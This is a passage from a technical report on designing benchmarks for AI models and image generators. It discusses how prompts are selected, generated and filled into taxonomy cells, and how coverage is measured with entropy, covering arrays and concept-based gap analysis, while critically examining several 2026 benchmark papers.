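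To validate the selection, Li and colleagues compared it with two random samples of 500 prompts from the same website. They ran 20 models on each set, had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers, and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena in April 2024. They counted a pair of models as separated if the confidence intervals of their scores didn't overlap, which differs from AutoBencher's measure of separability. To measure agreement, they scored a pair +1 if both rankings separated it in the same order, −1 if they separated it in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise.

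| | BenchBuilder's selection | Random sample 1 | Random sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models separated | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement with human votes | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Rank correlation with human votes | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The filtered prompts separated only slightly more pairs of models than the random sample, but they ranked those pairs as the human votes did far more often. This is surprising, because people cast those votes on ordinary Chatbot Arena prompts, which a random sample should represent better than a filtered one. Perhaps the judge model has little to check in vague and trivial requests, so its preferences there may differ more from people's. If so, BenchBuilder partly selects prompts that GPT-4-Turbo can grade, which is useful but different from selecting prompts that represent what people want.

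The filter had a similar effect on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, where agreement rose from 36.4% for a random sample to 88.6%. Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement with the general ranking was 90.9% with two judgements per prompt instead of one. The paper's headline figure of 98.6% comes from comparisons with votes on hard prompts only.

*DynEval* applies a related filter to the image prompts in DiffusionDB and sorts those that pass into three complexity tiers, "hard", "medium" and "easy". A program discards short prompts, so even the easy tier contains none as short as "a dog". It then ranks the rest with a formula that combines nine factors, including length and the number of objects. The tiers are based on the prompts' wording, not on how often generators fail.

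Each of the 500,000 selected prompts goes to only one of 36 generators, and the strongest generators get only prompts from the hard tier. This suits the goal of training a judge model on many kinds of mistake, but strong and weak generators never get the same prompt, so their images can't be used to compare them fairly. For comparisons, the project has a separate set of 1,000 prompts from four earlier benchmarks, and all 36 generators get every prompt. Only this smaller set covers the 42 subcategories evenly, with about 24 prompts in each.

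### Selecting with a guaranteed minimum

A filter can leave whole categories empty. Bathala, Shrimal and colleagues (2026), in *TACTICS*, instead require the selection to include a minimum number of segments from each category. They work on translation at Amazon, where a typical corpus consists mostly of short, common segments that any system translates well. Their categories come from style guides and include currency formats, dates and the polite French "vous". They tested four corpora, each with 57,524 to 83,522 segments and 80 to 149 categories, and the budget was 5,000 segments.

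If $\ell(s)$ is the set of labels on segment $s$, the selection $S$ must satisfy

$$|\{s \in S : c \in \ell(s)\}| \ge \kappa$$

for every category $c$ that has at least $\kappa$ segments in the corpus. The program meets this condition first, starting with the rarest categories. It then adds more segments from documents with many rare categories, because a segment such as "Click here" is hard to translate without its neighbours. It spends the rest of the budget on bringing the selection closer to the corpus, both in its mix of categories and in how much human editors had to correct.

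A segment can have several labels, so it can count towards several minimums at once. A prompt in a grid belongs to only one cell, so a grid needs more prompts to meet the same kind of guarantee. The labels also need to be right, and here they were uncertain, since two language models from different families agreed only moderately when labelling the same 100 segments (kappa 0.51).

The selection raised the average number of categories with at least 20 segments from 56, in a random sample, to 73. Bathala and colleagues also tested whether it helps identify the better of two translation systems. They knew which system was better because human reviewers had already given penalty points for errors in a large pool of segments. The table shows how often a sample from the Japanese–Chinese pool gave a statistically significant result in favor of the better system.

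| Segments in the sample | Random | TACTICS |
|---|---|---|
| 388 | 11% | 0% |
| 529 | 16% | 0% |
| 832 | 26% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 62% | 100% |
| 2,400 | 93% | 100% |

TACTICS goes straight from never to always because it picks nearly the same segments each time. It did better than random sampling with 1,600 segments and worse with 832 or fewer. For Japanese–English, random samples of up to 800 segments also separated the systems more clearly than TACTICS did. The paper's claim that TACTICS needs far fewer segments therefore holds only in some settings. In most settings, though, segments that both systems translated without errors made up a smaller share of TACTICS samples than of random or equal-quota samples.

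The selection also gives a poor estimate of the size of a difference. The true gap between the two Japanese–Chinese systems was 0.086 penalty points per segment. With 1,600 segments, TACTICS was off by about 0.087, nearly all of it from consistent overestimation, so the gap looked about twice as large as it was. Bathala and colleagues recommend using TACTICS to check each category and a separate random sample to estimate average quality.

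### Writing to quotas

Writers can produce prompts for cells that a log leaves empty, but experts are expensive. According to Li and colleagues, GPQA, a benchmark of about 500 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000. Labelling all 200,000 prompts for BenchBuilder cost about $500. Designers now give much of the writing to language models, mainly because of this price difference.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write benchmark questions. Six models wrote questions for nine sets covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's beliefs. Some sets were in Chinese, and some allowed questions about pictures. For each set, the models received a summary of an existing benchmark's topics and vocabulary, along with quotas for topic, question format, difficulty and the share of trick questions. After each batch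 of questions, a program checked which quotas were short and requested more questions of those kinds.

Ten models then answered the questions, and automatic checks removed those that were ambiguous, had a wrong stored answer or broke the format rules. The checks removed questions unevenly, leaving 14,893 of the original 16,669.

| Intended difficulty | Written | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
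| 1 (easiest) | 2,272 | 2,174 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 3,819 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 4,784 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 2,872 | 16.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 1,554 | 1,244 | 19.9% |

Trick questions also failed the checks more often than ordinary ones (18.5% compared with 8.1%). Because the program filled the quotas before the checks, the final sets contain fewer hard questions than planned. Designers who write to quotas need to recount after removing bad prompts and replace the ones lost from each cell.

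The choice of model to write the questions also matters. The checks removed 3.5% of GPT-5-mini's questions and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's. Zheng and colleagues report that models with more invalid questions also tended to write valid questions that separated the panel less well, with a correlation of −0.62. But this correlation comes from only six models, and without GPT-5-mini, which was the best on both measures, it is about −0.15. The link is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

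A model that is good at answering questions is not necessarily good at writing them. Among models that did both, the rank correlation between the two skills was only 0.37. Two people checked a sample of 146 questions and found a fatal flaw in five, too few to establish whether the automatic checks remove the right questions.

A model might also write questions that suit its own family. The widest test of this is the English computer science set, which included eight model families. OpenAI's models did 2.6 percentage points better on questions by their own family than on other questions, while Qwen's did 3.1 points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse. The other five families did between 0.2 and 1.8 points better on their own questions. A family that writes harder questions will do worse on its own work, so these gaps don't isolate favouritism. But they are large enough to change a close ranking,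 and having several families write prompts for each cell is a simple precaution.

### Generating a prompt for a given cell

With quotas, the writer still decides how to combine the categories. A program can choose the combinations instead and request one prompt for each. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that does this from a one-line task description. A "teacher" model first proposes the axes and their categories. It then lists ways to vary the wording without changing the answer, and writes the scoring criteria. Finally, it writes a prompt and a reference answer for each combination it is given, one at a time.

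For drug interactions, the teacher proposed four levels of severity, two mechanisms and four kinds of patient, which gives 32 cells. CoEval's rule sets a minimum number of prompts for every cell. With a budget of $N$ prompts and $K$ cells, the minimum is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{K} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 40 prompts, each of the 32 cells gets one and eight are left over. CoEval distributes the leftovers so that the totals on each axis are as even as possible. The running example divides evenly, but with a budget of 150 prompts for its 162 cells the rule would guarantee nothing, because the result rounds down to zero.

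A prompt can match its cell and still make little sense. For the cell with moderate severity, a pharmacokinetic mechanism (one drug changing how the body processes another) and pregnancy, the teacher wrote about a pregnant woman taking lamotrigine, a medicine for bipolar disorder, with oral contraceptives. The two drugs do interact, but a pregnant woman would have no reason to take contraceptives. A check of only the three labels would accept this prompt.

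Apartsin and Aperstein tested CoEval against known rankings. It ranked three models correctly on 191 science questions, though a random order would also be right one time in six. In a second test, it ranked 13 models with a correlation of 0.95 to the true order, compared with 0.88 for a plain average of the judges' scores. CoEval did better by giving more weight to questions that separate the models and to judges that agree with the other judges.

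Both tests used questions from existing benchmarks, since those have known answers. The tests are good evidence for CoEval's scoring method, but they don't show that its generated prompts would rank models correctly.

The generated prompts do appear in a comparison of six models across four domains. Three different models came first.

| Domain | Model in first place | How often it stayed first when the prompts were resampled |
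|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 88% |
| Code explanation | GPT-4o-mini | 60% |
| Legal analysis | Gemini Flash | 100% |
| Mathematics word problems | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% |

Gemini Flash had the best average over all four domains but led only in legal analysis, so someone choosing by the average would miss the top model in the other three. With just 25 prompts per domain, GPT-4o-mini's lead in code explanation could easily be luck. The evidence that law and mathematics have different winners is stronger. Resampling the same 25 prompts can't show whether the teacher wrote an unusual selection of legal questions.

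One clear advantage of new prompts is that no model can have memorised them. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a very small model on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5% on the same questions, ranking below the small model. On 100 questions the small model hadn't trained on, it scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%, which restored the right order.

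*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for image generators. It splits 14,845 long image descriptions into subjects, constraints, settings, lighting, camera angles and artistic media. To test whether pictures follow the prompt, a program combines a subject, a constraint such as a number or a position, and one supporting element, and rules exclude combinations that don't work. A language model then turns the combination into an ordinary sentence, and the same combination supplies a checklist for the judge. The requirements are easy to count because the program fixes them before the prompt is written. There are about a trillion valid combinations, so designers can draw a new set for every round of testing.

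DynT2I-Eval assigns difficulty levels by the kind of constraint. Colours and actions are easy, counting starts at medium, and the hard level emphasises spatial relations. These intended levels may not match measured difficulty. In GenEval 2, Gemini got the number of objects and their position right about equally often, which gives no reason to rate position as harder than counting.

### Joint cells and separate axes

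BenchBench's quotas set separate totals for difficulty, format and trick questions. A writer could meet all of them while making every trick question multiple-choice. The same can happen in the running example. Suppose the designers want 81 prompts about animals, with 27 at each level of specificity and 27 at each level of complexity. In each pair in the table, the first number shows one way to meet those totals, and the second shows an equal split among the nine combinations.

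| | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 27 / 9 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Medium specificity | 0 / 9 | 27 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| High specificity | 0 / 9 | 0 / 9 | 27 / 9 |

Both sets look balanced if the designers check one axis at a time. Suppose a generator passes 90% of prompts with low complexity, 70% with medium and 50% with high, and that specificity makes no difference. On the first set, its scores for low, medium and high specificity will also be 90%, 70% and 50%, so it will seem to struggle with specific prompts. On the second set, it will score 70% at every level of specificity, which is correct.

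Setting separate totals for specificity and complexity allows prompts to cluster on the diagonal, where the two levels match. Real prompts tend to cluster there because specificity usually rises with complexity.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) sampled from joint cells for this kind of reason. The paper tested AI agents that type commands into a computer. Each test item pairs a task with a version that has a hidden change. In one pair, the agent has to count error messages in log files. The changed version stores the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing.

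Every pair has five labels: how hard the original task is, how much harder the change makes it, how plausible the change is in real life, how faithfully the pair reproduces it, and what kind of change it is. A judge model assigned the last three. For the first two, GPT-5.4-mini and the weaker Ministral-14B attempted the tasks. Singh and colleagues needed the weaker model because GPT-5.4-mini solved many of the original tasks every time, which left little variation to sort by. If $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{novel}}$ are the success rates on the original and changed versions, the added difficulty is

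$$\delta = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}}}.$$

A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.25. Dividing by the original rate matters because a 20-point fall is a much greater loss for a task that agents solve 30% of the time than for one they solve 90% of the time.

Their approach has two drawbacks. GPT-5.4-mini is also one of the seven models that the benchmark scores, so chance successes and failures in its trials influenced which pairs were chosen. The influence is probably modest, because the trial results only sorted the pairs into levels and did not exclude those it passed. The final sets are also too small to give a meaningful score for each combination of labels. Four labels with three levels each make 81 combinations, even before the kind of change is included, and the three sets have 140, 118 and 87 pairs. Joint sampling on this scale can still keep one label from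 acting as a proxy for another.

### Filling the running example

A cell may have no prompts for two reasons. An *impossible cell* contradicts itself, such as a cell for questions that need only one step of reasoning and also need five. An *empty cell* is consistent, but nobody has found a prompt for it. The running example has few impossible cells because the designers judge specificity only among prompts of similar complexity, so every complexity level has vaguer and more specific prompts. Empty cells are more likely. For example, it is hard to think of a vague, simple prompt about food that good generators usually fail.

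Designers can drop an impossible cell without losing anything, but dropping an empty one hides a gap in what the score covers. They should limit the search in advance, for example to 50 serious attempts. If none of the 50 prompts belongs in the cell, then probably fewer than about 6% of prompts written that way would, and the designers can report the cell as empty for the generators they tested.

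The whole procedure could go as follows.

1. Go through the 162 cells and mark the impossible ones, with a reason for each. If there were 12, the remaining 150 cells would still get three prompts each, with 36 left over. The designers could put these where scores vary most.
2. Collect candidates. Start with real requests and have a judge model give them provisional labels. For cells with too few, ask people and several families of language models to write more. Record where each prompt came from.
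3. Draw three candidates at random from each cell.
4. Remove the labels, shuffle the prompts and have two people label them again without knowing the intended cells. They choose the domain, count the requirements and compare prompts of similar complexity for specificity. For difficulty, run the prompts on a fixed group of generators.
5. If a prompt belongs in a different cell, return it to the candidates under its new labels.
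6. Compare every prompt with every other, across the whole set, and remove near-duplicates.
7. Refill the cells that are now short, and repeat steps 3 to 6 until every cell has three prompts or reaches the search limit.

The blind check in step 4 will probably reject more prompts than the designers expect. If each of the four labels matches the intended one 88% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right for only 60% of prompts. About 292 of the first 486 would stay in their intended cells, and filling the set would mean checking about 810 prompts in total. Cells with high difficulty and low complexity would need far more attempts than average, because writers are bad at guessing which simple prompts generators will fail on.

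Suppose someone writes "a bakery window with a sign that says Closed" for the buildings domain, and both labellers put it under written signs. Step 5 returns this prompt to the candidates instead of deleting it because it may still be good. Deleting every prompt that people label differently would leave a set of unusually clear-cut requests, but real requests are often ambiguous. If the two labellers disagree with each other, a third person can choose the primary domain and keep the other as a secondary label.

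The levels of specificity are thirds of a ranking, so their boundaries move whenever prompts are added or removed. After the first round, the designers should choose a few prompts that mark the boundaries and compare all later candidates with those. They should also use the same group of generators in every round, because changing it would change what the difficulty labels mean.

A program can find near-duplicate prompts by comparing their numerical vectors, but a person should decide which to remove. The vectors for "a red cup behind a wooden chair" and "a wooden chair behind a red cup" may be almost identical, although the prompts describe different pictures. Conversely, a program might keep several of the PartiPrompts raccoon prompts because each names a different style.

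If a cell's candidates are a fair sample of real requests, the random draw in step 3 makes the cell part of a stratified sample, and the usual margins of error apply to the score. If a language model wrote all the candidates, the draw represents only what that model tends to write, which is often more uniform than what people ask for. Because step 2 records each prompt's source, the designers can score real and model-written prompts separately and check whether the generators rank differently on them.

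## Coverage

A prompt set's *coverage* is how much of the taxonomy it reaches. Once the cells hold prompts, designers can calculate coverage in several ways, and these methods can rank the same prompt sets in different orders.

### Share reached and entropy

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one prompt, regardless of how many. A set with 481 prompts about people and one about each of the other five domains scores 100%, the same as a set with 81 prompts per domain.

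Normalised entropy also reflects how evenly the prompts are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of prompts in category $i$ and there are $N$ categories, it is

$$\frac{H}{\log N} = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

where an empty category adds nothing to the sum. The result is 1 if every category has the same number of prompts and 0 if one category has them all. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ gives an *effective number of categories*, meaning how many equally full categories would produce the same entropy. The table shows four ways to divide prompts among the six domains of the running example.

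| Percentage of prompts in each domain | Share reached | Normalised entropy | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 100% | 0.88 | 4.9 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 0 | 83% | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0, 0 | 67% | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 99, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 100% | 0.04 | 1.1 |

The set that omits a domain has higher entropy (0.90) than the uneven set that includes all six (0.88). But for someone who wants to know how a generator handles abstract ideas, having no prompts about them is much worse than having only a few. Reports should therefore list the empty categories alongside the entropy figure. Entropy is also highest when all categories have equal shares, and whether they should is a question of balance.

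### Combinations of levels

Both measures are computed on one list of categories at a time, so they can miss combinations of categories that no prompt covers. In the 81 animal prompts described in the previous section, specificity and complexity always have the same level. That set covers every level of both axes and has an entropy of 1 on each, but it contains only three of the nine possible combinations.

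*t-way coverage* detects this. It is the share of all possible combinations of levels from $t$ different axes that occur in at least one prompt. For the 81 animal prompts, 2-way coverage of specificity and complexity is 3/9, or 33%. When $t$ is 1, the measure is the share of levels reached, and when $t$ equals the number of axes, it is the share of cells reached.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines this measure for software tests and gives a lower limit on the number of tests needed for full coverage, which is the product of the $t$ largest axis sizes. In the running example, six domains and three levels of complexity make 18 pairs. Each prompt contains only one pair, so covering them all takes at least 18 prompts.

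| $t$ | Combinations to cover | Fewest prompts that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 81 | 18 |
| 3 | 189 | 54 |
| 4 | 162 | 162 |

A set of tests that includes every combination of $t$ levels is a *covering array*. The one below covers every pair in the running example with 18 prompts. The three letters give the levels of specificity, complexity and difficulty (L for low, M for medium, H for high).

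| Domain | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | L H H | M L L | H M M |
| Animals | L L L | M M M | H H H |
| Buildings | L M H | M H L | H L M |
| Food | L H M | M L H | H M L |
| Written signs | L L M | M M H | H H L |
| Abstract ideas | L M L | M H M | H L H |

In the array, every domain appears once with each level of the other three axes, and every pair of levels from two of those axes appears twice. The array includes the dog, the Eiffel Tower and the circle of people from the report's first table. It covers every pair of levels, whereas 18 prompts from randomly chosen cells would cover about 72% of them on average. But it covers only 38% of the triples and 11% of the cells.

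Fifty-four prompts can cover every triple if the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2 and each domain gets nine combinations of levels, chosen by their sum. People and animals get the combinations whose sum is a multiple of 3. Buildings and food get those whose sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and written signs and abstract ideas get those whose sum leaves a remainder of 2.

Impossible cells make the smallest array harder to find. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem becomes NP-hard once testers forbid some pairs, so no known method stays fast as the number of axes grows. With four axes and a dozen impossible cells, a computer search should still be easy.

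### Why software testers accept a low *t*

Covering arrays come from software testing, where they save an enormous amount of work. Serra and colleagues give the example of ten on-off switches. They have 1,024 possible settings, but six tests are enough to cover every pair of switch positions. The largest number of switches that $n$ tests can cover in this way is

$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2 \rceil},$$

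where the brackets around $n/2$ mean rounding up. Ten tests can therefore cover every pair for as many as 126 switches.

Testers accept the gaps this leaves because most faults involve only a few settings at once. According to research that Qin and colleagues review, testing every pair of settings could detect over 70% of the faults in several software projects, testing every triple about 90%, and testing every combination of six nearly all. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on open-source programs and found that $t$-way coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a set would find.

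One test can expose an ordinary software fault because such faults are usually repeatable. Generative systems are less consistent. An image generator that fails 30% of high-complexity prompts about food will probably pass a single prompt of that kind.

### Presence is not measurement

A single prompt is enough to include a category in a benchmark, but not enough to estimate a generator's success rate in that category. If a generator passes the only prompt in a category, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar prompts runs from 2.5% to 100%. Three passes out of three raise the lower end to 29%, which is still too low to be useful.

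The next table applies this to the running example's 486 prompts, assuming equal numbers in every cell and a pass rate of 60%.

| Result for | Number of prompts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One level of complexity | 162 | ±7.5 points |
| One domain | 81 | ±10.7 points |
| One level of complexity with one level of specificity | 54 | ±13.1 points |
| One domain with one level of complexity | 27 | ±18.5 points |
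| One cell | 3 | Too few to estimate |

The set includes prompts in every cell, but it can measure performance only for groups much larger than a cell. Achieving a margin of error of 10 percentage points in every cell would take up to 96 prompts per cell, or 15,552 in total.

Some measures from software testing give higher scores to test sets with less repetition. Qin and colleagues describe *interaction diversity*, which divides the number of combinations covered by the number that the same tests could have covered without repeating any. For pairs, the 18-prompt array scores 75% and the full set of 486 scores 2.8%. The array is the better choice for software testing when faults are repeatable, but a benchmark designer needs the repeated combinations to make an estimate.

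A better measure for benchmarks is the share of categories that have at least a set number of prompts. Bathala and colleagues, who worked on selecting translation segments, counted categories with at least 20. With that minimum, the running example covers 100% of its pairs and none of its triples or cells.

Thin coverage still has some value. A category without prompts gives no evidence, and the designers may not notice that a generator fails there. An average over 162 thinly filled cells can also be fairly precise even when no single cell's score is. But covering a category is not enough reason to report a score for it.

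### What agent benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) measures the coverage of a whole field by comparing 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The paper's domain taxonomy has 23 job families, such as management and legal work, which divide into occupations and typical tasks. Its skill taxonomy has 41 work activities, such as getting information.

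To save money, they did not classify every task. For most of the larger benchmarks, they drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then listed every place in the two taxonomies where each task belonged. It found a valid place for 91.2% of the tasks in the taxonomy of job families and for 95.5% in the taxonomy of activities.

People also checked a sample of the labels, but the paper contains two different accounts of the check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three annotators reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% for domains and 93% for skills. By either account, roughly one label in ten is doubtful. Some tasks have no obvious domain. "Build a music recommendation system", for example, could belong to media or computing.

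The 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy, figures that match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. Skills are easier to cover because many jobs share them and a single task can involve several. Domain coverage is also lower partly because the taxonomy includes physical work such as manufacturing, which few computer agents attempt.

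Benchmark size was only weakly related to coverage. The table compares GDPval, a set of projects from industry experts, with WorkArena, which tests office tasks in a web browser, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The counts are converted from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families | Work activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 of 23 | 24 of 41 |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 6 of 23 | 9 of 41 |
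| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 of 23 | 7 of 41 |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 13 of 23 | 35 of 41 |

GDPval's 220 tasks cover 11 of the 13 job families that the benchmarks cover between them, while WorkArena, with 77 times as many tasks, covers six. Wang and colleagues classified only 300 WorkArena tasks, so they may have missed rare ones. But when they shuffled those 300 and applied the stopping rule again, the rule ended the search after about 100 tasks on average, so the remaining thousands probably add little coverage.

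The share of categories reached also doesn't show the heavy concentration in computing, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. People in other job families do most of their work on computers too, but those families hardly appear.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
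| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Legal work counts as covered, but it makes up only 0.3% of the 19,179 examples in this part of the analysis. That is about 60 examples, spread across benchmarks with different rules and scoring. Coverage of skills is also uneven. The benchmarks include 35 activities, but a disproportionate number of tasks involve getting information or working with computers. Very few involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to designers favouring tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check.

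In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 activities and found none for the physical and managerial ones. This is lower coverage than 35 out of 41. However, Hudson labelled each benchmark by what it mainly measures, whereas GPT-5 could list every activity a task involved. The choice of what to label changes the coverage figure even when the taxonomy stays the same.

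### Sixteen benchmarks and 55 subdomains

Coverage changes even more with the taxonomy. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) created Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks for AI agents. They started from the same US occupational data, left out work that isn't meaningfully digital, and grouped the rest into 55 subdomains. They matched the published categories of 16 major earlier benchmarks to these subdomains, with help from a language model. Together, those benchmarks missed 13 of the 55 subdomains.

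GDPval covered 16 subdomains, or 29%, compared with 48% of the job families in the study by Wang and colleagues. The tasks are the same, but the percentages differ because narrower categories are harder to fill and because matching published categories is different from labelling individual tasks. A coverage percentage therefore means little without its list of categories, and percentages from different taxonomies aren't comparable.

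MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, covers 26 subdomains, the most of any earlier benchmark for which Sun and colleagues list a count. Humanity's Last Exam covers 20 and SWE-bench five. But MMLU's subdomains cover only knowledge of subject matter, and an agent that can answer questions about accounting may still be unable to prepare a set of accounts.

Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 subdomains because its developers collected tasks to fill them. Any benchmark built from a taxonomy will cover that taxonomy well. The finding about the 13 gaps is more useful, though it also depends on where Sun and colleagues drew the boundaries.

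A benchmark can cover every subdomain without reliably measuring performance in each one. Running a leading agent on a single task cost $3 to $10 on average, so Sun and colleagues offer a smaller set of 55 tasks, one for each subdomain. This set has full coverage and an entropy of 1. Its best pass rate in June 2026 was 23.6%, which is a reasonable rough estimate of performance across the whole range of work. But an agent's failure on the only task in a subdomain is almost no evidence of how it would perform on the rest of that subdomain.

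### FLAME and the textbook taxonomy

Designers can aim for even coverage from the start. The best-documented recent example is FLAME, described in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. FLAME takes its taxonomy from textbooks. An expert chooses books that cover a field. The major parts of each book become areas, and the chapters become competencies within those areas. The expert merges overlapping chapters from different books. This takes only a few hours because the books already organize most of the material.

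FLAME then writes multiple-choice questions for each chapter. Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as the designer and Claude Opus 4.6 as the checker.

1. The designer summarises the chapter's concepts, rules and methods, and records which ones depend on others.
2. It works out a solution before it writes the question. The solution is a chain or network of steps, each of which applies something from the chapter to an earlier result.
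3. It writes a question that this solution answers, along with wrong options.
4. It adds any information that a reader without the book would need.
5. The checker confirms that each step is valid, that the answer follows, and that every other option is wrong. The designer repairs any faults.
6. The designer shortens the question and removes references to the book, and a further check looks for contradictions and unclear wording.
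7. The checker accepts or rejects the result. A rejected question goes back for repair and repeats the checks, up to a fixed number of attempts.
8. A program removes near-duplicates within the chapter.

Writing the solution first makes checking easier, because following a finished solution takes less skill than solving the problem. The procedure produced 1,854 questions from 84 chapters of five textbooks for $515. The questions form three benchmarks, on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance.

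One expert per field independently solved a sample of the questions, taking about 24 minutes per question. In random samples, the answer key was wrong for three of 100 machine-learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. FLAME compares this with error rates of 5% and 6.5% that other researchers found in two well-known benchmarks. The machine-learning sample is too small to confirm an improvement, since three errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.5%. A second check is more convincing, because the experts found only two errors in 88 questions that at least one of the two strongest models had answered wrongly, where bad answer keys should be most common.

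To compare coverage, GPT-5-mini assigned the questions in existing benchmarks to FLAME's competencies. The machine-learning comparison used the relevant parts of Humanity's Last Exam and of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Field | Benchmark | Questions | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | FLAME | 970 | 0.98 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.81 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.68 |
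| Corporate finance | FLAME | 685 | 1.00 |
| | Best of three earlier benchmarks | 537 | 0.84 |
| Personal finance | FLAME | 199 | 0.96 |
| | Best of three earlier benchmarks | 357 | 0.74 |

The comparison penalises small sets. A set of $n$ questions can fill at most $n$ categories, so if there are $N$ categories and $N > n$, its normalised entropy can't exceed $\log n / \log N$. With 50 categories, 21 questions could reach 0.78 at best, and 21 questions drawn at random from a perfectly even pool would average about 0.71. The low figure for Humanity's Last Exam may therefore be mostly a result of its small size. In contrast, 85 questions drawn the same way would average 0.91, so MMLU-Pro's 0.81 probably reflects some concentration. The finance results are stronger evidence of concentration, because some of the earlier benchmarks have hundreds of questions and still cluster in a few topics.

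Covering topics evenly revealed differences that an overall score would hide. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems but differed considerably on online and sequential learning (learning from data that arrives bit by bit). One open model did well in most areas but came last among the open models in online and sequential learning. Results for single chapters are much less certain. FLAME has an average of 22 questions per chapter, so a model that scores 70% on a chapter of that size has a margin of error of about 19 points.

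FLAME's questions are spread evenly only across topics. The finished benchmarks contain only hard questions, one of three difficulty levels, so their normalised entropy for difficulty is 0. If difficulty were treated as a full axis, the benchmarks would cover at most a third of the combinations of topic and difficulty. All the questions are also multiple-choice. A score of 0.98 for coverage of machine learning accurately describes coverage of chapters, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the benchmark represents everything people ask about machine learning.

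### Coverage without a taxonomy made by hand

A coverage figure can't show that a taxonomy lacks a category. If no axis in the running example deals with lighting, the set could reach all 162 cells without a single prompt for a night scene. One way to find such gaps is to use categories that nobody defined in advance.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) derive their categories from a language model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break that activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a programming loop or a recipe's cooking time, and a language model writes a short description of each one.

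The method runs every question of a benchmark through the model and records how strongly each concept responds. If $s_{c,i}$ is the average response of concept $c$ per token (a word or part of a word) in question $i$, and there are $K$ concepts, the coverage of $c$ is

$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}.$$

A value of 1 means the concept gets as much of the benchmark as the average concept, and a value near 0 means it is missing.

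Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to ten benchmarks with the model Llama 3.1 8B. Most concepts got little coverage, and a few got a great deal. Nine of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts, and 314 concepts were missing from all ten. These included explaining why the assistant needs more information, explaining its limitations, and classifying things under regulations. In a separate analysis with another model, SWE-bench had little on compilers or computer security, which fits the fact that none of its twelve software projects deals with either.

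Most gaps of this kind are harmless. A mathematics test doesn't have to cover football, for example, and a language model judged only 5% to 35% of Llama's concepts relevant to any given benchmark. Someone must still decide which missing concepts matter, and that requires a view of the task space much like the one behind a hand-made taxonomy. But the designers start with a list of candidates they might never have thought of.

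The method can't find a gap for a concept that the model itself doesn't represent. A response also shows only that a concept is present in the text, not that the question tests it. For instance, concepts related to editing photographs responded to image metadata and scripts. The results were stable when Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the questions. When they switched to features from a different model, the broad themes were similar but the individual concepts differed. The themes are therefore more trustworthy than the exact count of 314.

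### Coverage and failures found

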